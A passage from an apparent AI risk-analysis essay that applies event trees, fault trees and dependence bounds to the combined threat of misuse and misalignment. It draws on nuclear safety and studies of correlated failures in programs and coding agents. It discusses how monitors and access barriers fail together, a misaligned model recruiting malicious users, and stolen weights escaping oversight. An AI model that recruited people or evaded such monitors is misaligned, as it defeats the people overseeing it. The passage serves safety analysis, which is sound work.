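The top path, for example, has a probability of 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.0060. No year can follow two paths, so the analyst can add the paths' probabilities to get a total of 0.0083, or about one in 120. Misuse and misalignment occur together in only 3% of years, but those years account for 72% of the risk. An analyst who assumed independence would get well under half of the total.

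The tree uses five numbers, compared with four for the fully independent version and fifteen for a full description. Allowing for amplification can therefore take only one extra number.

Amplification enters this tree in two places. Misuse makes misalignment more likely, and misuse and misalignment together make the barriers more likely to fail. The first effect changes the total here only because of the second. If both barriers failed with probability 0.02 on every path, the total would be 0.0029 whether P(A | U) was 0.05 or 0.30. The fault tree was insensitive to P(A | U) in the same way.

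Each barrier must be weaker on the combined path, because a shared cause alone can't explain the figure of 0.20. Two barriers can't both fail more often than either one does, so if each failed with probability 0.10, the joint probability could be at most 0.10, even with a β of 1. The barriers might weaken if the reviewers who should be checking the model's own behavior are busy with the malicious user.

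Amplified severity is also easy to include because an event tree can have as many end states as the analyst wants. Suppose the loss is 1 unit when one threat alone causes harm and 5 units when both cause harm together. The expected loss is then 0.0014 + 0.0009 + (5 × 0.0060) = 0.0323 units a year, and the combined path accounts for 93% of it.

Calley and Knudsen draw one tree for each initiating event, a habit from nuclear practice that could cause double counting here. A developer who copied it would have a misuse tree with a total of 0.0074 and a misalignment tree with a total of 0.0069. Adding them gives 0.0143, which is much too high because both trees include the combined path. The developer could instead assign each year with both threats to whichever came first, or use a single tree for the whole year, as above.

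The other habit is dropping rare paths to keep a large model manageable. This is usually harmless, since most accident sequences are too unlikely to affect the total. But a developer who ranked paths by how often the threats occur would drop the combined path first, because it is rarer than misuse alone (7% of years) and misalignment alone (4.5%). The ranking should use each path's contribution to harm, which the developer can't know before estimating how the barriers perform on that path.

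### The same numbers in the opposite order

Misalignment might instead come first, with a misaligned model recruiting malicious people. The tree for this order starts with P(A), which is 0.030 + 0.045 = 0.075. Misuse then occurs with probability 0.030/0.075, or 0.40, in years with misalignment and 0.070/0.925, or about 0.076, in other years.

- Misalignment (0.075)
  - Misuse (0.40), both barriers fail (0.20): harm 0.0060
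  - No misuse (0.60), both barriers fail (0.02): harm 0.0009
- No misalignment (0.925)
  - Misuse (0.076), both barriers fail (0.02): harm 0.0014
  - No misuse (0.924): no threat, so no harm

Every combination of events has the same probability as before, and so does serious harm. This is true whatever the probabilities are, because P(U) × P(A | U) and P(A) × P(U | A) both equal P(U and A). Yearly counts of misuse, misalignment and harm would fit both trees equally well, however many years of data the developer had.

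The trees have different implications for interventions. A developer could try to make the model robust, so that misuse no longer makes it misaligned and P(A | U) falls back to 0.05. Or it could limit the model's contact with outsiders, so that a misaligned model can't recruit anyone and P(U | A) falls to 0.076. The table gives the probability of serious harm after each of several measures, assuming each works perfectly and has no side effects.

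| Measure (illustrative figures) | If misuse leads to misalignment | If misalignment leads to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Stop misuse from making the model misaligned | 0.0038 | 0.0083 |
| Stop a misaligned model from recruiting people | 0.0083 | 0.0039 |
| Prevent all misuse | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |
| Prevent all misalignment | 0.0020 | 0.0015 |
| Halve the chance that both barriers fail against both threats | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |

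Breaking the link between the threats cuts the risk by more than half if the developer has correctly identified which threat influences the other, but otherwise has no effect. If a shared cause such as a rushed release produced the same numbers, breaking the link in either direction wouldn't help. Strengthening the barriers on the combined path is less effective than breaking the right link, but it works whichever way the influence runs. This makes it attractive at the moment, because probably no developer knows the direction.

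Preventing all misuse or all misalignment works best, because either one eliminates the combined path, but neither is realistic. If misuse leads to misalignment, preventing all misuse leaves half as much risk as preventing all misalignment. If misalignment leads to misuse, the two work about equally well.

The order of events in a reactor accident is rarely in doubt. Calley and Knudsen recommend putting the event tree's headings in the order in which the events would occur, as far as possible, and the plant's emergency procedures largely determine that order. An AI developer has no such procedures for misuse and misalignment, so the order has to come from dated incidents or from experiments, such as those in which fine-tuning on harmful examples made a model misaligned.

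### Fault trees inside the branches

To show why both barriers fail, analysts usually give each heading its own fault tree and connect it to the branch on which that system fails. This is called fault-tree linking. To calculate how likely a path is, they join the fault trees for all the failures on it with an AND gate, reduce the result to minimal cut sets, and only then put in numbers.

Calley and Knudsen work through a case in which a plant has ten disturbances a year and needs one of two cooling systems to respond each time. Both systems draw on the same tank, which fails with probability 0.00001. The first system also needs both of its two pumps, and the second needs its single pump. Each pump fails with probability 0.01. Both systems fail if the tank fails, or if the second system's pump fails along with either of the first system's two pumps. The probability of this is 0.00001 + 0.0001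 + 0.0001 = 0.00021 per disturbance, so both systems fail 0.0021 times a year.

If the analysts had calculated each system separately and multiplied the results, they would have got about 0.0020 a year. This is close to the correct figure only because the tank is so reliable. If the tank failed as often as a pump, the correct probability per disturbance would be about 0.0102, but multiplying would give 0.0006, 17 times too low. The tank contributes only about 5% of the risk in the original case, but Calley and Knudsen calculate that the risk would be nearly 5,000 times higher if the tank were certain to fail.

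The faulty update from the fault-tree example works like the tank. Suppose the event tree has a separate heading for each barrier, and the failure probabilities from that example apply on every path with a threat. The monitor, B1, fails with probability 0.0984, and both barriers fail with probability 0.0263. On the branch where the monitor has already failed, the access limit, B2, therefore fails with probability 0.0263/0.0984, or about 0.27, rather than 0.0984.

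The shared event also affects the branches where the monitor works. There was no faulty update on those branches, so the access limit can fail only by itself, with probability 0.08. These branches don't lead to harm in the running example, but they would matter to a developer who wanted to know how often only one barrier would be working.

An event can also be shared between threats and barriers. Theft of a model's weights makes misuse more likely and puts the stolen copy beyond the reach of the developer's monitor. If an analyst includes the theft in the fault tree for misuse but omits it from the tree for the monitor, the analysis will contain a path on which the developer monitors the thief's copy. To rule this out, the analyst must carry the theft through every later heading on the path.

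The same system may need different fault trees on different paths. Calley and Knudsen say that this is common in nuclear plants, because the demands on a system depend on the accident. An emergency pump may be adequate for a small leak but not for a larger one. In the running example, each barrier would need one fault tree for years with a single threat and another for years with both. The second would include causes of failure that arise only when the threats coincide, such as the overstretched reviewers.

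Recovery also depends on the path. If staff have an even chance of restarting one of the first system's pumps in time, the plant's figure drops from 0.0021 to 0.0016 a year. Calley and Knudsen apply this chance only to the combination of failures that includes that pump. Similarly, an AI developer might be able to shut down a misaligned model on its own computers before the model does serious harm, but the developer can't count on doing this with a stolen copy.

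### What the analyst has to know in advance

An event tree contains only the sequences that someone thought to put in it. In a reactor, the equipment helps analysts identify what could happen. Ragheb's *Event Tree Analysis* (2013) points out that reactor trees consist of physical things that obey physical laws, whereas the quality of a decision tree depends mainly on the analyst's skill and judgment. The NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the Reactor Safety Study, explains that event trees are a modified form of decision trees, which mathematicians had developed mostly for business problems. The new name fit better because reactor safety systems are largely automatic, so an accident involves few decisions.

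That reason doesn't apply to AI. A malicious user makes decisions throughout an attack, and a capable misaligned model may also choose its next step. In this respect AI risk resembles the business problems more than the reactor, and its event trees will depend more on judgment. Calley and Knudsen also acknowledge that nuclear risk assessments typically leave out errors of commission, in which people do something harmful rather than fail to do something necessary. In the running example, misalignment is the AI equivalent of such an error.

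An event tree has to put its headings in some order. If misuse can come before or after misalignment, the analyst has to model both orders, each with its own probabilities. Because a tree only runs forward in time, the analyst also has to add new headings for every round if misuse and misalignment repeatedly contribute to each other.

Extra headings soon make a tree unmanageable. Each yes-or-no heading can double the number of paths, so ten headings can give 1,024, and the probabilities may differ on every path. In a 1983 guide, the NRC estimated that the event trees and system models for one nuclear plant would take 29 to 38 person-months. Murray and colleagues keep their AI models smaller by avoiding steps whose outcome would send an attack down a different path, but this gives up branching, the feature of event trees that is most useful for modeling amplification.

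More detail can also make the estimates worse. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different mechanism, so that the combined result matches no coherent scenario. Suppose one expert puts P(A | U) at 0.30 while thinking of a criminal's fine-tuned private copy of the model, and another puts the probability that both barriers fail at 0.20 while thinking of the model on the developer's own computers. Multiplying the two numbers gives a probability that describes neither situation. Experts at a workshop organized by Jackson and colleagues were also skeptical of very detailed models, which may give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

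But a tree with too little detail has its own problem, because yes-or-no branches hide differences of degree. Suppose that misuse in the running example can be minor or serious:

| Misuse (illustrative) | Probability | P(A) in such a year | Both barriers fail if A also occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Serious | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

These figures are consistent with the original tree. P(U) is still 0.10, P(A | U) is still 0.30, and harm on the combined path is still (0.08 × 0.20 × 0.025) + (0.02 × 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.0060. But an expert might work out the barrier figure by averaging over all years with misuse, four fifths of which involve only minor misuse. That would give 0.10. The correct figure for the combined path is 0.20, because serious misuse is more likely to lead to misalignment and so makes up nearly half of the years on that path. Splitting the misuse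 heading into no misuse, minor misuse and serious misuse avoids this error. Calley and Knudsen's method allows such a split, but it adds more paths and more numbers to estimate.

Those numbers would have to come mostly from expert judgment, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed answers without earlier data to calibrate on. In a more encouraging test, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, including three they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. But this was only one expert, and the probabilities described attacks without AI, which have a long record, while there is no record of years in which misuse and misalignment occurred together.

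The result is very sensitive to these unobserved numbers. If P(A | U) could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.60, and the chance that both barriers fail against both threats anywhere from 0.05 to 0.50, the probability of serious harm ranges from 0.0032 to 0.0317, a factor of ten, even with the tree's other three numbers held fixed.

Drawing the tree in both orders lets an analyst check whether an expert's estimates are consistent. The analyst asks for P(U) and P(A | U), then separately for P(A) and P(U | A). Each pair should multiply to the same probability of both threats. An expert who gives 0.10 and 0.30 for the first pair but 0.075 and 0.10 for the second has implied probabilities of 0.03 and 0.0075, and needs to revise at least one of the four estimates. Matching products would show only that the expert is consistent, and consistent estimates of events that have never happened can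 still be wrong.

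## What assuming independence does to risk estimates

If the marginal probabilities of misuse and misalignment stay fixed, a positive correlation between them raises the chance that both occur in the same year and lowers the chance that at least one does. Whether it raises the expected loss depends on how much harm the two threats do together. Amplification goes beyond correlation because it can also raise the marginal probabilities and weaken the barriers.

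### How much two threats can overlap

Suppose P(U) is 0.10, the marginal probability P(A) is 0.05, and nobody knows how U and A are related. As before, all figures in the running example are illustrative.

Both threats can't occur more often than the rarer one does, so P(U and A) is at most 0.05. The lower limit comes from the chance of at least one threat. Adding the two marginal probabilities counts years with both threats twice, so

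P(U or A) = P(U) + P(A) − P(U and A)

Since this can't exceed 1, P(U and A) must be at least P(U) + P(A) − 1. That is negative here, so the lower limit is 0. Writing p and q for the two marginal probabilities gives the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(U and A) ≤ min(p, q)

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) give the proof in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the US. They credit the mathematician Maurice Fréchet with showing in 1935 that the bounds cannot be narrowed without more information.

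| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both threats in a year | 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| At least one threat in a year | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.15 |

The values in the two rows move in opposite directions. If misalignment occurs only in years with misuse, the chance of both is highest, at 0.05, and the chance of at least one is lowest, at 0.10. As with the shared shock, positive dependence concentrates the same threats in fewer years.

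The possible errors also differ in size. The independent figure of 0.145 for at least one threat can't be far wrong, but the true probability of both threats could be ten times the independent figure. In a fault tree, assuming independence can therefore cause much larger relative errors at AND gates than at OR gates, and developers rely on AND gates whenever they stack barriers. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If they always fail together, a single technique with a failure probability of 0.01 would be one-tenth as likely to fail as all ten combined.

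Analysts often describe where a case falls between the limits with a correlation coefficient, ρ. To calculate it for two events, score each year 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then take the ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores. Rearranging the formula for correlation gives

P(U and A) = pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The square root is about 0.065 here. A ρ of 0.1, which most people would call weak, raises the chance of both threats from 0.005 to 0.0115, more than double. The effect is larger for rarer events. If each event had a probability of one in 1,000, the same ρ would make the two coincide about 100 times as often as they would if they were independent. Ferson and colleagues list the idea that small correlations are safe to ignore as a myth about dependence.

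Another of their myths is that correlation can always take any value from −1 to 1. In the example, a ρ of 1 would make the chance of both threats 0.070, which is impossible because it is more than P(A). When q is the smaller probability, the highest possible ρ is

√(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)))

The highest possible correlation between misuse and misalignment is 1 only if p and q are equal. Here it is 0.69, and the lowest is −0.08. An expert's estimate of 0.8 would therefore be impossible, and an estimate of 0.6 would mean that nearly nine in ten years with misalignment also had misuse.

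A correlation can also change while the shared cause stays the same. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari, 2026) measures dependence between two layers of encryption that protect a secret key, using a scale whose maximum is always 1. Even on this scale, the value changes when the layers' separate causes of failure become more or less likely. In the earlier model of a shared shock with probability 0.02, ρ is about 0.27. If a developer halved the probability of every separate cause of misuse and misalignment, ρ would rise to 0.43. An analyst who kept it at 0.27 would underestimate by a third the chance that both threats occur.

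### When dependence changes the expected loss

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Leaving barriers aside for now, suppose that misuse and misalignment each cause a loss of 1 unit when they occur alone. If losses add, a year with both has a loss of 2 units, and the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 units a year. Any amount of dependence gives the same result, because dependence only moves losses between years and leaves the average unchanged.

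Now suppose that both threats together cost 20 units, perhaps because emergency teams can cope with one crisis but not two. Each year with both threats then costs 18 units more than the sum of the separate losses, so

expected loss = 0.15 + 18 × P(U and A)

The expected loss is 0.15 if the threats never coincide, 0.24 if they are independent and 1.05 if they overlap as much as possible.

For a combined loss of c units, the multiplier is c − 2 instead of 18. It is negative if the combined loss is less than the sum of the separate losses, as it would be if both threats took down the same power grid, which could only go down once. If c is 1, the expected loss equals the probability of at least one threat, so positive dependence lowers it. An analyst should therefore find out whether the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses before putting much effort into measuring the dependence.

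The additive case gives some support to summing separate risk estimates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the basic measure for thresholds on AI misuse, and estimates it from a set of representative scenarios in each domain. If the harms from different scenarios add, summing their expected harms is correct even if the scenarios are dependent. But within one scenario, harm usually requires several failures, and the expected loss depends on how often they happen together. If two barriers each fail with probability 0.10, the expected loss from a threat that must get past both could be up to ten times the estimate that assumes independence, even when losses add.

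A regulator may also care more about very large losses than about the average. Suppose that each threat alone causes $0.6 billion of damage and both together cause $1.2 billion. The expected loss is $90 million a year however dependent the threats are. But damage exceeds the $1 billion threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 only in a year with both threats, and the chance of such a year ranges from 0 to 5% depending on how the threats are related. If each threat alone caused $1.2 billion of damage, the chance of exceeding the threshold would be between 10% and 15%, and positive dependence would lower it.

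A 1992 paper by Smith and colleagues argued that risk assessors could ignore small correlations when estimating the average of simple sums and similar functions. According to Ferson and colleagues, analysts then mistakenly applied this advice to rare, extreme outcomes, which are usually what risk assessments are meant to estimate.

### The event tree without its dependence

In the event tree, the probability of serious harm was 0.0083. Misuse raised the probability of misalignment from 0.05 to 0.30, and the probability that both barriers failed was 0.02 against one threat and 0.20 against two. Each row of this table adds a simplifying assumption to those in the rows above.

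| Assumption (illustrative figures) | Serious harm |
|---|---|
| None: the full event tree | 0.0083 |
| The threats are independent, with the correct marginals of 0.10 and 0.075 | 0.0047 |
| The barriers are no weaker against both threats than against one | 0.00335 |
| P(A) is 0.05, its value in years without misuse | 0.0029 |
| The two barriers fail independently of each other | 0.00145 |

The last figure is the one from the original running example. Together, the assumptions lower the estimated risk from one in 120 to one in 690, even though the estimates of how often misuse occurs and how often each barrier fails against a single threat are correct.

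The change in P(A) is easy to overlook. A developer who tests for misalignment without any malicious users will measure a probability close to 0.05, but if misuse makes models misaligned, the probability over all years is 0.075. Adding a correlation can't correct the developer's estimate, because the correlation formula takes the marginal probabilities as given.

Correcting only one of these errors can make the estimate worse. Take the analyst in the third row, whose figure is 0.00335, and suppose this analyst learns that the threats coincide in 3% of years but still assumes that the barriers fail with probability 0.02 against both. The estimate drops to 0.0029, further from the true 0.0083. The reason is the same as for expected loss. If b is the chance that both barriers fail when they face both threats,

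serious harm = 0.0035 + (b − 0.04) × P(U and A)

Here 0.0035 is the sum of the two separate risks, 0.02 × (0.10 + 0.075). When b is 0.04, twice the 0.02 used for one threat, the overlap between the threats doesn't affect the total. More overlap makes serious harm less likely if b is below 0.04 and more likely if b is above it. With b at 0.20, as in the tree, each extra percentage point of overlap adds 0.0016 to the total.

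### What the error does to priorities

Halving the probability of misuse lowers the risk from 0.0083 to 0.00465 (44%) in the full event tree, but only from 0.00335 to about 0.0024 (28%) in the model with independent threats and equally strong barriers. The absolute reduction is about four times as large in the full tree. The independent model leaves out that preventing misuse also reduces misalignment and makes the barriers face both threats less often.

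The 44% figure applies if misuse leads to misalignment. If misalignment leads to misuse instead, halving misuse at every branch cuts the risk by 41%, so the conclusion hardly depends on which leads to the other.

Assuming independence can also reverse the ranking of two safety measures. Suppose engineers find a way to halve the chance that both barriers fail, but it works only when the barriers face a single threat. The engineers test it against one threat at a time, so they don't notice the limitation.

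| Measure (illustrative) | Cut in risk, full event tree | Cut in risk, independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the probability of misuse | 44% | 28% |
| Halve the probability of misalignment, with or without misuse | 38% | 20% |
| Halve joint barrier failure against one threat only | 14% | 50% |

The independent model has only one figure for the barriers, so it applies the improvement everywhere and ranks it first, whereas the full tree ranks it last.

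After that improvement, the combined path would account for 84% of the remaining risk, up from 72%, even though total risk would have fallen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* gives a similar warning about recovery from catastrophes. Preventing the more recoverable ones makes the average remaining catastrophe look less recoverable, so analysts should compare total risks as well as conditional probabilities.

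Assuming independence also undervalues work on shared causes. In the earlier example of rushed releases, misuse and misalignment were both more likely in one year out of ten. With the event tree's barrier figures, the risk in that example is 0.0056, and it falls by 62% if the developer never rushes a release. An analyst who gets the change in both marginal probabilities right, but treats the threats as independent and the barriers as equally strong, would calculate a fall of 43%. If separate teams assess misuse and misalignment, each may also count only its own share of the benefit when arguing for a slower release.

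A similar argument applies to choosing barriers. Dung and Mai think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from existing ones, even if it fails more often. Suppose the existing barrier fails with probability 0.10. One candidate for a second barrier fails with probability 0.05 overall, but 0.40 when the existing barrier has failed. Another candidate fails with probability 0.15, whether or not the existing barrier has failed. The more reliable candidate leaves a 0.04 chance that both barriers fail, while the less reliable one leaves a 0.015 chance.

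Alotaibi and colleagues use the floor set by shared causes to derive a limit on how much a second layer can reduce risk. If the first layer fails from its own causes with probability a, and a shared cause that defeats both layers has probability c, a second layer can reduce the chance of failure by a factor of at most 1 + a/c. For the faulty software update, where a is 0.08 and c is 0.02, even a second layer with no faults of its own would reduce the risk by at most a factor of five. If the shared cause is at least as likely as the first layer's own failures, the second layer can at most halve the risk.

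They therefore recommend dealing with shared causes before adding layers, but removing only the most likely one may achieve little. Their own illustration also uses invented probabilities. In it, the two encryption layers share an authentication key, computers and staff. Giving each layer its own key lowers the chance that both fail from about one in 3,100 to one in 13,000. Separating nearly all the computers and staff as well lowers it to about one in a billion.

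Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion about financial firms whose AI agents all run on one underlying model. A flaw in that model creates a risk that doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows, so they favor limiting dependence on any single model in advance. They also argue that monitoring can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. This stronger claim assumes that reviewers can't intercept an irreversible action, which may be false if a developer can hold such actions until someone has checked them. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't measure how large the shared risk is.

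### Too much dependence, or the wrong sign

An analyst who distrusts independence might instead assume that misalignment occurs only in years with misuse. With the event tree's marginal probabilities and barriers, this gives a risk of 0.0155, nearly twice the tree's own figure. If the threats never coincided, the risk would be 0.0035. The independent estimate of 0.0047 can therefore be too high by about a third at most, but too low by a factor of more than three. So overlooking positive dependence is more worrying than overlooking negative dependence, as long as the barriers are much weaker against both threats at once.

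If the barriers are no weaker against combined threats than against single ones, an analyst who assumes the strongest possible dependence between threats, to be cautious, will get the lowest possible risk estimate. For example, when both barriers fail with probability 0.02 against any combination of threats, complete overlap gives a risk of 0.0020, while threats that never coincide give 0.0035.

The dependence could also be negative. Alotaibi and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose budget covers an attack on one layer but not both. Misuse and misalignment could be negatively dependent because models differ, if Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that some alignment techniques make misuse easier. Suppose an analyst doesn't know which of two equally likely kinds of model a developer will release. An obedient model has a 0.18 chance of misuse and a 0.01 chance of misalignment.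 For a less obedient model, the chances are 0.02 and 0.14.

The averages are still 0.10 and 0.075, but the chance of both threats is 0.0023, compared with 0.0075 under independence. The risk of serious harm is then about 0.0039. Assuming independence would overestimate this risk by a fifth, and carrying over the event tree's positive dependence would overestimate it by more than a factor of two.

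Overestimating dependence can misdirect money just as underestimating it can. If the threats are independent and the barriers are equally strong against both, the best measure is the third in the table of priorities, improving the barriers. A developer who trusted the event tree would instead pay to halve misuse, which would cut risk by 28%, when improving the barriers would have cut it by 50%.

Adding dependence to a model can require many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have forty-five, and that estimates of these correlations can be too uncertain for including them to improve the model. This seems a fair objection to estimating every correlation, but not to estimating the few that matter, which tests of the barriers can identify. If b turned out to be close to 0.04, the developer could safely assume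 that the threats were independent and concentrate on something else.

### Using bounds when the dependence is unknown

*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) explains that basic events are usually treated as independent on the grounds that the gates already capture all the dependencies. Ferson and colleagues consider this unrealistic as a general approach, because tracing every dependence back to independent causes soon becomes unmanageable. They recommend starting with no assumption about dependence, calculating the highest and lowest possible risk, and narrowing the range only as evidence justifies it.

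Their main example is a fault tree, originally by Vesely and colleagues, for a tank that ruptures if its pump runs too long. Assuming independence, the chance of a rupture is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ each time the system operates. With no assumption about dependence, it could be anywhere between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The true risk could therefore be up to four times the estimate that assumes independence, but not much lower than that estimate.

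Almost all of this range comes from the tree's single AND gate, which requires a pressure switch to fail together with at least one of three other components. When Ferson and colleagues assumed a weak correlation at this gate, the range nearly disappeared, even though they made no assumption about one of the other dependencies. When they dropped the assumption about this gate, the upper limit rose to 1.35 × 10⁻⁴. An engineer who wanted a better estimate should therefore study how the pressure switch fails, and would not need to study most of the other dependencies.

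*Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022), which analyzes the same tank, describes earlier work as showing that the independent calculation underestimates the chance of failure. But bounds alone show only that the calculation may be an underestimate, and by how much.

The method initially gives a very wide range for the original running example. Each row below adds an assumption to those above it.

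| What the analyst assumes (illustrative figures) | Serious harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing about dependence | 0 to 0.10 |
| Whether a threat occurs has no bearing on whether the barriers fail | 0 to 0.015 |
| The two threats are not negatively dependent, and neither are the two barriers | 0.001 to 0.0145 |
| The beta factor for the barriers is at most 0.3 | 0.001 to 0.0051 |

The fully independent estimate is 0.00145, near the bottom of the final range. The third row requires only the sign of the dependence, which an expert may be able to judge even if they can't estimate its size. Knowing the sign rules out a risk of zero but hardly lowers the upper limit. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the barriers fail together, so a limit on the beta factor narrows the range much more.

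The assumption in the second row needs the most scrutiny. It would be wrong if attackers waited until the monitor was down, or if the barriers were weaker against both threats, as in the event tree. If the analyst can't defend it, the upper limit returns to 0.10.

A range from 0 to 0.10 may be too wide to guide a decision. Ferson and colleagues argue that a range too wide to act on is a reason to collect better data, and that a precise answer based on an unsupported assumption only hides the need for that data. Their argument is convincing for tanks and pumps, which engineers can test. For catastrophes involving both misuse and misalignment, some of the data may never exist, and the range may stay wide. A developer can still use it to decide which dependence to investigate first.

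Bounds are harder to calculate when severity is continuous, such as dollars of damage, because many different patterns of dependence can have the same correlation. One number is enough to describe the dependence between two events that each either happen or don't. Ferson and colleagues took two quantities, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25, and calculated bounds on their sum. Knowing that the correlation was exactly zero didn't narrow the bounds at all for the most extreme totals. An analyst who found no correlation between the damage from misuse and the damage from misalignment would therefore still know very little about the chance of an extreme combined loss.

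*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) describes a way to handle such cases. The analyst divides the range of each uncertain quantity into slices with known probabilities and calculates the highest and lowest result for every combination of slices. An optimization program then searches for the assignment of probabilities to these combinations that gives the highest or lowest risk, while keeping each slice's total probability at its known value.

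Data on joint performance can also narrow the bounds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) considers systems in which several AI agents must all succeed, such as four agents that each succeed 75% of the time. If they always fail together, the system works 75% of the time. If their failures never overlap, one of the four is always failing and the system never works. Assuming independence gives 32%, which would be dangerously optimistic in the second case, while the guaranteed minimum of zero is correct but useless. In one of the paper's comparisons, measurements of the agents running together raised the guaranteed minimum to 41%, compared with 25% using only data on pairs.

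## Measured overlap in the failures of AI models and safeguards

The figures for dependence in the running example are invented, but researchers have measured part of the problem by counting how often programs, AI models and safeguards fail on the same cases. They compare this count with the number expected if failures were independent. The best-known of these experiments predates modern AI.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

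In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a majority of three fails on about three inputs in a million. Airbus already used a two-program form of this method to control the slats and flaps of its A310 when Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such failures are independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

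Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a simple missile-defense program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They did not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times the 127 or so that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

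The common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson don't blame the instructions either. Some students had misunderstood the geometry. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 tests, and another failed 37 of those same tests and no others.

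Knight and Leveson warn that their result covers a single task. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together without any contact between their authors. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on input x. Now pick two programs at random. On any particular input, they fail independently, each with probability θ(x). Averaged over all inputs, the result is

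P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the usual prediction under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so we should expect independently written programs to fail together more often than independence predicts. The rushed releases in the earlier example had the same effect, with bad years in place of hard inputs.

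Suppose, with illustrative figures, that one in ten harmful actions is hard to recognize, and that two barriers each miss 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Each barrier misses 10% overall. Both miss (0.9 × 0.05²) + (0.1 × 0.55²) = 3.25% of harmful actions, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Giving the barriers separate staff and computers wouldn't change this, because the overlap comes from actions that are hard for both to recognize.

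Shared failures limit the benefit of redundancy even when each component is very reliable. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. Because some inputs are harder than others, the factor is about 100, and getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs instead of five. When more than half of programs would fail on an input, adding programs to the vote makes the majority more likely to get it wrong.

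Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance between what is hard for one method and what is hard for the other. A covariance can be negative, so programs developed by methods with opposite weaknesses could fail together less often than if their failures were independent. The beta factor can't represent this. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) followed up on the faults behind correlated failures and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not do much to reduce such failures.

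Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the covariance formula to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. He proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses flaws introduced by the writer by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. A ratio above one means the two models tend to fail together. Ghanem expects models with the same origins to score above one when they build, defend and attack software, but calls this a hypothesis that nobody has tested across all three roles.

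### The experiment again, with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI instead of students. They combined five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts at the same missile-defense program. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on the same million tests.

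Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The overlap varied widely between pairs. In 146 pairs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same tests in 81 of these pairs, while the correlation was zero or below in 40, so an average correlation would describe neither group well. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

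Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that groups failed on an average of 131 tests, compared with 387 for single programs. The share with no failures was 68% for groups and 56% for single programs. They consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the individual failures. Without it, the average program failed on about 173 tests, so much of the benefit of voting came from outvoting that one program. Voting could do little about the common mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 tests.

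This experiment again covers a single, famous task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They excluded problems that nearly every program solved or failed, and programs that couldn't pass three basic tests. About two thirds of the remaining program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. The overlap was stronger on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed, such as the largest permitted size.

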